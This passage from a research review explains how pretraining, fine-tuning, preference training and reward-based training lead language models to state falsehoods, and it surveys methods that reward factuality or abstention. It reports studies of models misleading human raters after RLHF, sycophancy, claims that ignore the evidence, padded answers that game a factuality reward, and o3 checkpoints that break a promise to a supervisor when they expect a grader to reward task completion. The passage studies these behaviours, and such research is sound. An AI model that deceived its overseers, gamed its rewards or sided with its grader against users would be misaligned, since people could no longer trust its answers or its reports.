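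Each version should also get a prompt with solved examples, and the tuned versions should get their chat template as well. If a refitted probe improves after SFT only when the chat template is used, the gain probably comes from the model's familiarity with the format. If it improves with both prompts, SFT has more likely made truth easier to read from the model's activations.

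## Finding which part of the training causes false answers

Any stage of training can contribute to a false answer. Pretraining leaves gaps in what the model has learned. Supervised fine-tuning may teach it to answer anyway, preference training may favour answers that only sound right, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers usually gives no credit for abstaining. Some of the evidence for these causes comes from experiments that changed one feature of the training, while weaker evidence comes only from comparing released models.

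### Why pretraining produces errors

A base model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove this by showing that a base model that is bad at telling valid statements from errors must also generate errors.

They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible errors. A base model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Then

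$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is how often the model generates an error, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}$ is how often it misjudges a statement on the test, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates statements above the probability threshold and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

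The proof counts the two kinds of mistake the model can make on the test, accepting an error and rejecting a valid statement. Each error that the model accepts has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as they appear among the test's errors. If the model rejects many valid statements, then much of the training distribution lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must generate statements from below the threshold as often as they occur in the training distribution. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so their total probability is small, at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest of the output from below the threshold must be errors.

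Suppose a model has learned nothing about the birthdays of 1,000 people and spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 possible statements about them. Each statement has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model rejects every statement and gets half the test wrong. Since no statement is above the threshold, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1,000/364,000, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's true error rate of 364/365.

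Real models learn some birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound for facts that follow no pattern. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} + \delta \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{k} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $k$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $s$ is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question receives an answer only once in the data. With 100 million examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, a calibrated model must err at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the guarantee falls to about 8%.

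The model may well have memorised the facts it saw once. They matter because a statistical method devised by Alan Turing uses them to estimate how many facts the model never saw. If 20 of 100 birthday statements are about people who appear only once, then roughly 20% of further statements would be about someone new.

A model could avoid all these errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then be badly calibrated. All of its output would be above the threshold, while that reply makes up very little of the training text, so $\delta$ would be close to 1. Pretraining discourages this, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss with a simple rescaling of its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models. Post-training need not preserve calibration, and a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise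 replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

The theorem is sound, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Its singleton bound also assumes that each fact has only one wording and no connection to other facts. Errors in the training text would probably lead to more false answers, since models copy misconceptions from it. Models can also answer falsely when the prompt contains everything they need. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one. DeepSeek-V3's error therefore came from how it processed the word.

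Outsiders can't compute the singleton rate of a commercial model without its training data. The theorem explains why a base model guesses, but it does not establish how many of a chatbot's errors come from this cause or why post-training hasn't removed them.

### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

In a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that SFT can teach a model to make up answers. Suppose a training example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the model learned about the film in pretraining, the example teaches it to state what it learned, but otherwise the example teaches it to answer without any basis. The people who write the examples usually can't tell which case applies.

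Leo Gao had described a more general version of the problem in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). When a model imitates someone who has more information, the best it can do is guess the missing information and then act as if the guess were correct:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $x$ is what the person writes and $h$ is the information that the person has and the model lacks. If the model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible birth dates, it best imitates a writer who knows the date by picking one of the three with those probabilities and stating it without qualification. Its token probabilities may be perfectly calibrated, but a reader would see no sign of doubt.

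Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, concludes that training a model to answer questions from memory requires reinforcement learning, because made-up answers will tend to score badly. Goldberg also warns that a model trained to imitate another model's answers may learn to make up some answers and to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the two models have learned different facts. Much of the Tülu 3 SFT data consists of answers written by other models.

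Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first is that InstructGPT's SFT model hallucinated less than either GPT-3 or the RLHF model. This is weak evidence against Goldberg's argument, because OpenAI measured those rates on tasks with a supplied text, and the argument concerns questions without one. The second, stronger objection is that if SFT updates all the model's parameters, an example about "Solo" may teach the model the title, as pretraining would have done. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model learns the fact or the habit of guessing.

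### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and questions about facts such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked it each question 170 times, using ten different sets of example questions and answers. If the model never gave the right answer, they labelled the fact unknown. They divided the other facts by how often the model's most probable answer was right.

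Then they fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of examples, each from one category. They tested it on new questions, once when accuracy on separate validation questions peaked (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and again after 50 passes:

| Facts in the training examples | All questions, at peak | All questions, 50 passes | Best-known facts, at peak | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
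| Top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Long training on unknown facts cut overall accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8%. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Equally long training on facts that the model had produced only in random samples did less harm, and training on facts that its top answer got right at least sometimes did almost none. The number of training passes alone therefore can't explain the damage.

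Gekhman and colleagues also mixed known and unknown facts in different proportions. Across these runs, accuracy closely followed

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U,$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model had learned to answer. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown examples should therefore cost about 4.2 points. In the actual run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. The harm also spread to kinds of question that were absent from the training set, although the effect there was less than half as large.

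The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its accuracy peaked, it had learned few of the unknown ones, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. In this set-up, a developer who stops training early can avoid most of the harm.

When the researchers replaced the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know", long training no longer reduced accuracy, which stayed at 61.8% on the questions the model answered. This suggests that the damage comes from learning specific unfamiliar answers, since the questions were the same. At peak accuracy, the model trained on relabelled examples answered 59% of the questions, so about 36% of all its replies were right and 22% were wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong without relabelling.

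The main experiment supports the imitation argument less directly than it may seem to. Schulman and Goldberg predicted that a model would learn to guess where it should abstain, but these models never abstained, either before or after training on unknown facts. The experiment shows instead that they lost access to facts they had known. Interference between facts could cause this without any general habit of guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sun et al., 2025) reports that once a model has learned a new fact, the words of that fact's answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, so it's unclear how much the figures would vary across models.

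### Guesses that match the unfamiliar training examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the imitation argument more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training examples, but can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. It should then give the same mixture of answers to unfamiliar questions after training.

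Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version of the data, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, half were B and half were C. Familiar questions had evenly spread answers in both versions. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C, as the researchers had predicted.

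One experiment with trivia questions compared three sets of training answers. A model trained on the true answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and it gave that reply about equally often whether or not a test question was familiar. This rules out the possibility that a model learns when to say "I don't know" merely by being trained on the phrase often enough.

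These experiments show that SFT can determine how a model responds at the limits of its knowledge. But they used short answers and narrow training sets, while ordinary instruction data contains long answers on many subjects.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested data of that kind in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. They split detailed answers written by people into separate claims and used the base model's token probabilities to estimate how uncertain it was about each one. They removed the most uncertain quarter of the claims, had a language model rewrite the rest as fluent answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on the original and the reduced data. Then they measured the share of true claims in each model's new answers.

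With the full LFRQA dataset, which covers fields such as finance and biomedicine, removing the unfamiliar claims raised the share of true claims in biographies from 50% to 71% for Llama and from 50% to 54% for Qwen. Every combination of model and data tested improved. Training lasted only three passes, so stopping early doesn't always prevent the harm, contrary to what Gekhman and colleagues' results might suggest.

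But a model can raise its share of true claims by making only safe ones. In every setting, an AI judge told to ignore whether answers were true found Llama's answers less informative after training on the reduced data. The results for Qwen were mixed, and with the full dataset its descriptions of obscure subjects became both more truthful and more informative, so caution can't fully explain the gain in truthfulness. Removing claims also shortens the training answers, so a control that removed the same number of familiar claims would show how much of the gain comes from shorter answers and how much from avoiding unfamiliar facts.

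### What raters and reward models prefer

Preference training can favour a false answer when raters can't recognise the error, or when they value something else more than accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing comparisons between answers and found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started, so preference training is unlikely to be its only source.

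In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people have limited time to check answers. RLHF made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. In any evaluation that relies on the same kind of rater as the training, a model can therefore seem to improve when its errors have only become harder to spot.

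Reward models can themselves be biased toward answers that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one followed by a high confidence score and the other by a low one. The scores were random, so they carried no information about the answer's quality. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when raters had rejected the answer.

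PPO with such a reward model generally raised the accuracy of Leng and colleagues' models, but it worsened both the calibration error and the AUROC of their stated confidence. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model to prefer low confidence after rejected answers and high confidence after chosen ones. PPO with the corrected reward model gave better-calibrated confidence than PPO with the original one, even when both used the same prompts. Because that comparison changed only the reward model, it is good evidence that the reward model's bias causes some of the overconfidence. However, the comparison concerns confidence scores that the model writes after its answer, and a model could become overconfident in this way without stating more falsehoods.

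A reward model can also give the wrong scores to answers on unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data had correct answers, the reward model gave high scores to wrong answers on unfamiliar subjects, and when those examples all had wrong answers, it gave low scores to right ones. Reinforcement learning with the first kind of reward model would reward made-up facts on unfamiliar subjects.

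According to The Decoder, Schulman also criticized rankings because they record which of two answers is better but not by how much, so they give little guidance on when a doubtful claim is worth making. He warned that raters approve of what is convincing and "what sounds right".

### When claims stop following the evidence

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training for user satisfaction makes a model indifferent to the truth. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In their main experiment, an assistant helped a customer choose a product and could see information that the customer couldn't. The researchers varied whether this information confirmed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, ruled it out, or left it unknown.

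The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature:

| Information available to the model | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, the model usually claimed that the feature was there, whatever the information showed. The effect is large, and it comes from directly comparing the model before and after training. But the training aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, which in a shop favors encouraging answers unusually strongly. A developer who told raters to check facts might see a much smaller effect.

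To find out whether the model's beliefs had changed too, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about each claim and took the probability of "true" as its belief, $p$. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would also score near 0, so the researchers check the sign of the correlation to identify lying.

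A model might have beliefs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in four statements. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the correlation between its beliefs and claims is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it instead claims that only the first and last are true, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

A higher index can mean that the model has lowered the level of belief at which it makes a claim, without becoming indifferent to the truth. Suppose the model claims that every statement is true except the one with a belief of 0.1. Its claims still follow the order of its beliefs perfectly, but the index rises from 0.05 to 0.27. Liang and colleagues report that RLHF increased claims most where belief was low, which fits a lower threshold at least as well as indifference.

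Either way, *Machine Bullshit* concludes that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. This agrees with the probing results of Bottman and Oblomkov, whose bluffing models still separated the two kinds of problem internally. The evidence from *Machine Bullshit* is less direct, because it infers the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions, and training could have changed those answers too.

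### Why preference training sometimes improves truthfulness

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four small models, three from the Pythia family and Llama 7B, on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%. Most of the fall came from the SFT stage, in which the models imitated the answers that raters had preferred, rather than from preference training. The models also became much more likely to agree with statements expressing stereotypes, again mostly because of SFT. Li and colleagues suspect that the data made the models more inclined to agree with users.

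By contrast, the RLHF used for InstructGPT nearly doubled GPT-3's TruthfulQA score, and DPO raised the score of Tülu 3 8B by more than nine points. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which RLHF and DPO led models to repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

DPO lowered truthfulness scores in one recipe and raised them in another, so the algorithm alone doesn't determine whether a model becomes more truthful. Differences in data and models probably explain much of this. Anthropic's dataset contains answers from an early language model, and its raters compared them for helpfulness and harmlessness. Tülu 3 learned from judgements by a much stronger model.

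The effect of preference training also depends on the kind of falsehood. Raters can often recognise a well-known myth, so preference training can discourage it, but they are much less likely to notice a wrong date in the biography of an obscure person. The same round of training could therefore improve TruthfulQA scores and increase confident errors about obscure facts, as happened with Tülu 3 8B at the DPO stage. A study that uses only TruthfulQA would miss the increase in errors.

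### Why rewarding right answers encourages guessing

RLVR usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, a guess is worth

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$$

points on average, and "I don't know" is worth 0. The guess wins whenever its chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, and found that nine of ten popular ones gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who want high scores thus have a reason to produce models that guess, even if they never train on the benchmarks themselves.

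The strength of this effect depends on the training algorithm. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a question, of which two are lucky guesses, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is 0.25. The lucky guesses score 0.75 above the average, and the wrong answers and abstentions both score 0.25 below it, so the update discourages abstaining as much as being wrong.

A group in which every answer fails gives GRPO no training signal, so training discourages abstaining only through questions where a guess sometimes succeeds. If each guess has a 20% chance of being right, a group of eight includes at least one right answer 83% of the time. If the model also stops abstaining on questions that it never gets right, it must have generalised from the questions it sometimes gets right.

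Kang and colleagues tested whether the reward encourages guessing by training Llama 2 7B with PPO under two reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more if abstaining also scored −3, and abstained more if it scored 0. In the second scheme, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%. Since only the value of abstaining changed, this is strong evidence that the reward causes the guessing, at least in a model of this size.

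Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) report a similar effect from ordinary reasoning training in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They wrote maths problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, and found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce how often models declined to answer them by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training data largely restored the refusal rate. The effect is therefore avoidable in reinforcement learning and depends on which responses are rewarded in training.

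### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning significantly increased hallucination. Its mathematical analysis gives three reasons besides the incentive to guess. Rewarding only correct final answers makes the training updates noisy, the need to keep exploring adds randomness to the output, and training can settle on a confident wrong answer.

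*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao et al., 2025), however, reports that models trained with both SFT on reasoning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards generally hallucinated less. Models with only one of these stages tended to have more problems. Yao et al. also note that DeepSeek reported better results on SimpleQA for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI reported more hallucination for o3. OpenAI's later model gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as o4-mini. Both are reasoning models, so training a model to reason doesn't by itself determine how often it guesses.

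Comparisons between models that differ in data, size and rewards for abstaining can't identify which difference causes false answers. They can also mislead if they report only the number of errors, because a model that reasons for longer may attempt more questions and so give both more right answers and more wrong ones.

### False claims inside answers that earn a reward

Rewarding a model's final answer also reinforces the reasoning before it, including any false claims. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, investigated whether models memorize such claims. In their illustration, a model suggests that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". The checker evaluates only the final answer, so training makes the whole text more probable.

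They trained six open models with GRPO, on trivia questions and on questions about stories that the models had to answer from memory. For each training question, they took a false claim from a response that had reached the right answer, and turned the claim into a multiple-choice question with three other false options. They then measured how much more often the model chose its own false claim after the relevant stage of training:

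$$m(h) = \text{average recall of } h \text{ afterwards} - \text{recall of } h \text{ just before}$$

Recall rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For false claims from questions left out of the training, it rose by only 0.17 points, so a general change in the models can't explain the increase. The probability of generating the claims also rose sharply after the relevant update and stayed higher.

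Retracting a claim made almost no difference, as the increases for retracted and unretracted claims were within 0.2 points of each other in every model. The effect was strongest on the hardest training questions. The models' probability of abstaining on the reinforced falsehoods fell by 7.23% on average. False claims appeared in between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning, which is often enough for this to matter.

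An increase of about 5 points is modest, and choosing a false claim from a list isn't the same as stating it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that the test measures a change in the tendency to recall a claim, not the rate of hallucination in ordinary use. The training also improved accuracy on new questions, by 3.22% for trivia and 8.93% for the stories over two passes. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model more accurate overall while teaching it particular falsehoods.

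### Models that side with the grader

Training on rewards might also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred completing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

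| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. They changed comparatively little when users and developers conflicted and no grader was involved, so the later checkpoints were probably not just better at absorbing the documents.

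The experiment tested promises and coding style, so it provides no direct evidence about factual errors, and its evidence for a trend comes from a single training run. But it suggests a way for false answers to go undetected in evaluation. A model that gives honest answers because it expects a grader to reward them may behave differently when it expects the grader to reward a confident answer or miss an error. Testing the same checkpoints on questions they can't answer, with documents about whether the grader gives credit for abstaining, would show whether this happens.

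### Controlled experiments and comparisons of released models

The causes with the best experimental support are unfamiliar facts in SFT and rewards that give no credit for abstaining. In both cases, researchers changed the suspected cause and kept the rest of the training nearly the same.

| Proposed cause | Best evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Facts missing from the pretraining text | Mathematical proof | How many of a chatbot's errors it explains |
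| Unfamiliar facts in SFT | Controlled experiments on several base models | Size of the effect in large, mixed datasets |
| Reward models that favour confidence | Controlled change to the reward model | Whether more falsehoods result, or only more stated confidence |
| Raters who favour agreeable or persuasive answers | Preference data and comparisons before and after training | How far better raters and instructions reduce it |
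| No credit for abstaining | Controlled change to the reward | Size of the effect in the leading models |
| False claims in rewarded reasoning | Controlled experiment on six open models | Effect on ordinary answers |
| Reasoning training in general | Before-and-after experiments and comparisons of released models, with conflicting results | Which part of the training matters |

Nobody has shown how much each stage of training contributes to the false answers of a leading commercial model. That would require retraining the model with one stage changed at a time, which only its developer could do.

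A researcher with checkpoints from each training stage can narrow down when a particular false answer appeared. If the base model, prompted with solved examples, already gives the same wrong answer most of the time, the answer probably comes from pretraining. If the base model's answers vary and the SFT model settles on one, the SFT data is worth searching for similar examples. If the SFT model abstains and a later checkpoint answers, the likelier causes are the preference pairs or the reward. These tests show when the behaviour changed, and retraining without the suspected examples would then show whether they caused it.

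## Training a model to answer in line with what it knows

Developers can reduce false answers by rewarding a model during post-training for answers that pass a fact-check, for abstaining instead of answering wrongly, or for expressing confidence that matches its accuracy. But a model can also earn these rewards by making fewer claims, padding its answers with safe claims, or abstaining when it knows the answer.

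### Preference pairs from fact-checks

DPO needs pairs of answers in which one is better. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built such pairs without human judges. They had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into separate claims, and a smaller model checked the claims against Wikipedia. They marked as preferred whichever of any two biographies of the same person had the larger share of supported claims. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes per biography, so checking them all by hand would have taken over 400 hours.

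A second version did not use Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. An ambiguous question can by itself give a claim a low score. For example, a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might answer "basketball", which would lower the score of the claim that he plays the cello.

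The table shows the average number of facts that versions of Llama 2 7B gave in biographies of people left out of the training:

| Model | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% |
| SFT on biographies | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% |
| DPO, Wikipedia check | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% |
| DPO, model's confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% |

The Wikipedia version made less than half as many errors as the SFT model and gave more correct facts. The confidence version cut errors by about as much but gave slightly fewer correct facts. It also can't correct a falsehood that the model repeats in nearly every sample.

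Human checkers confirmed the gain for Llama 1, finding that the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% with the Wikipedia version. However, GPT-4 rated that version as less conversational than the SFT model on 78% of questions for Llama 1 and 66% for Llama 2.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from biographies to general requests. In its pilot study, Llama 2 7B wrote more accurate biographies with retrieved documents than from memory, but training on the retrieval-assisted biographies made the model less accurate. After DPO that preferred them to the model's own biographies, only 23.5% of its claims were correct. The figure was 41.6% when both answers in each pair came from the model's memory and a fact-check chose between them. This fits the evidence that SFT on unfamiliar facts encourages false answers, and it suggests that accurate training answers can do harm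 if the model couldn't have produced them itself.

Their full method therefore treats factual requests separately. A request for a brief history of coffee counts as factual, but one for a story about a pig going to the moon doesn't. For factual requests, the SFT examples are the base model's own answers, and the DPO data includes pairs chosen by fact-checking. For other requests, the method keeps the answers that people wrote.

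With Llama 2 70B, this lowered the number of errors per biography from 35.0 under standard SFT and DPO to 28.5 and raised the number of correct claims from 24.6 to 25.9. An AI judge preferred the new model's answers to general requests 51.2% of the time, so it seemed no less helpful. Standard SFT followed by DPO on only the factuality pairs cut errors further, to 23.9, but the judge preferred that model's answers only 40.8% of the time.

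### What an independent reproduction found

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested five factuality methods and could not fully reproduce the published results for any. For Lin and colleagues' method, they reproduced the gain in accuracy but not the result for helpfulness. The judge preferred the retrained model's answers 37.7% of the time instead of 51.2%. The original reward models and judge were unavailable, and the use of substitutes may explain some of the difference.

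Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ran the same tests on each resulting model. Apart from two results on long answers, no method did significantly better than the original model. This considerably weakens the case that the published gains would carry over to other models. It doesn't rule out the methods, because the original model had already had extensive post-training, the researchers trained only small add-ons to its weights, and one method got about a tenth of the training used in its published version.

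Some of the rewards also had clear flaws. One method, FactGRPO, uses reinforcement learning with a reward that includes

$$\frac{S}{1+T},$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $S$ is the number that evidence supports. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 scores 0.67, and one with 16 out of 20 scores 0.76, although 80% of the claims are supported in both. The model can therefore raise its reward by writing more. Supported claims also count when they have nothing to do with the question, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims.

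Evaluations can have the same flaw. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the scoring, the measured share of correct claims fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

Rewarding completeness causes a related problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a model for covering the points on a checklist made its answers more complete, but also wordier and less accurate. Adding a reward for making each part of the answer both necessary and correct raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), by contrast, adds a completeness reward because fact-checking ignores what an answer leaves out. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also notes that rewarding accuracy alone can lead to very short answers.

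### Rewarding only answers without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the answer earns 1 if it contradicts none of them and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an answer makes eight claims that are each 99% likely to be right and two guesses that are each 50% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the answer has no errors 23% of the time. Dropping the guesses raises this to 92%, but raises the average share of correct claims only from 0.89 to 0.99. Rewarding the model only when the whole answer is correct therefore gives it a much stronger reason to leave out guesses than rewarding it for the share of correct claims.

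This training reduced the reasoning model Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. On PopQA, where the prompt allowed "I don't know", wrong answers fell by 44.4%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under a reward based on the share of correct claims. The five methods in the reproduction study did not include Chen and colleagues' method.

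An abstention contradicts no document, so it gets the same reward as a right answer. A model trained on this reward alone would score highest by always abstaining. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a KL penalty. They also stop training if a checkpoint loses more than 10% on any test of general ability. How often the model abstains therefore depends on the penalty and the stopping rule as well as on what it knows.

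### Preference pairs from the model's own knowledge

A fact-check shows whether an answer is true, but not whether the model had the knowledge to give a better one. In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) included this second kind of information in the training data, a method they call reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). They asked each of five chat models questions based on Wikipedia and collected several ordinary answers to each question, plus some that they had prompted the model to phrase as uncertain. Then they scored the answers for agreement with one another and with the right answer. They added the score of a probe that used the model's activations at the end of the question to predict whether the model knew the answer.

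When a model's answers to a question were consistently right, Liang and colleagues ranked a right answer above an admission of uncertainty. When the answers were consistently wrong, they ranked the admission above a made-up answer. When the results were mixed, they ranked right answers first, admissions second and made-up answers last. They then trained a reward model on these rankings and used it for PPO.

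The reward model quickly learned when to prefer an admission of uncertainty. Its final accuracy was 82% to 89% on questions outside the chat model's knowledge, 66% to 94% on those within it, and 58% to 78% on mixed ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have used the chat model's internal knowledge, since it started from the same weights. That is plausible, but a reward model could also do well by detecting obscure names. The labels also came partly from a probe on the chat model's activations, which would make them easier to learn for a model that started from the same weights.

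After PPO, average scores on eight knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 3.2 points, and TruthfulQA scores rose for four of the five models. These results show that the training did little harm to general ability. Liang and colleagues didn't report how often the models abstained, or whether they abstained on questions they couldn't answer, so the results don't show that the training taught them to do so.

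### A reward that separates abstaining from error

Ordinary correctness rewards encourage guessing because an abstention scores no better than an error. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 50% confidence. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with a two-valued reward, which gave −1 for abstaining too. The 20% guess still averages −0.6 under this reward, but that is now better than the −1 for abstaining.

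The training used GRPO, so whether it encourages abstaining depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose that two of eight answers are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.25, so the abstentions are above average and training makes them more likely. If five answers are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the average is 0.5, and training makes abstaining less likely.

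These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know":

| Source of answers and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Web pages, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Web pages, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Memory, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
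| Memory, two-valued reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Memory, three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

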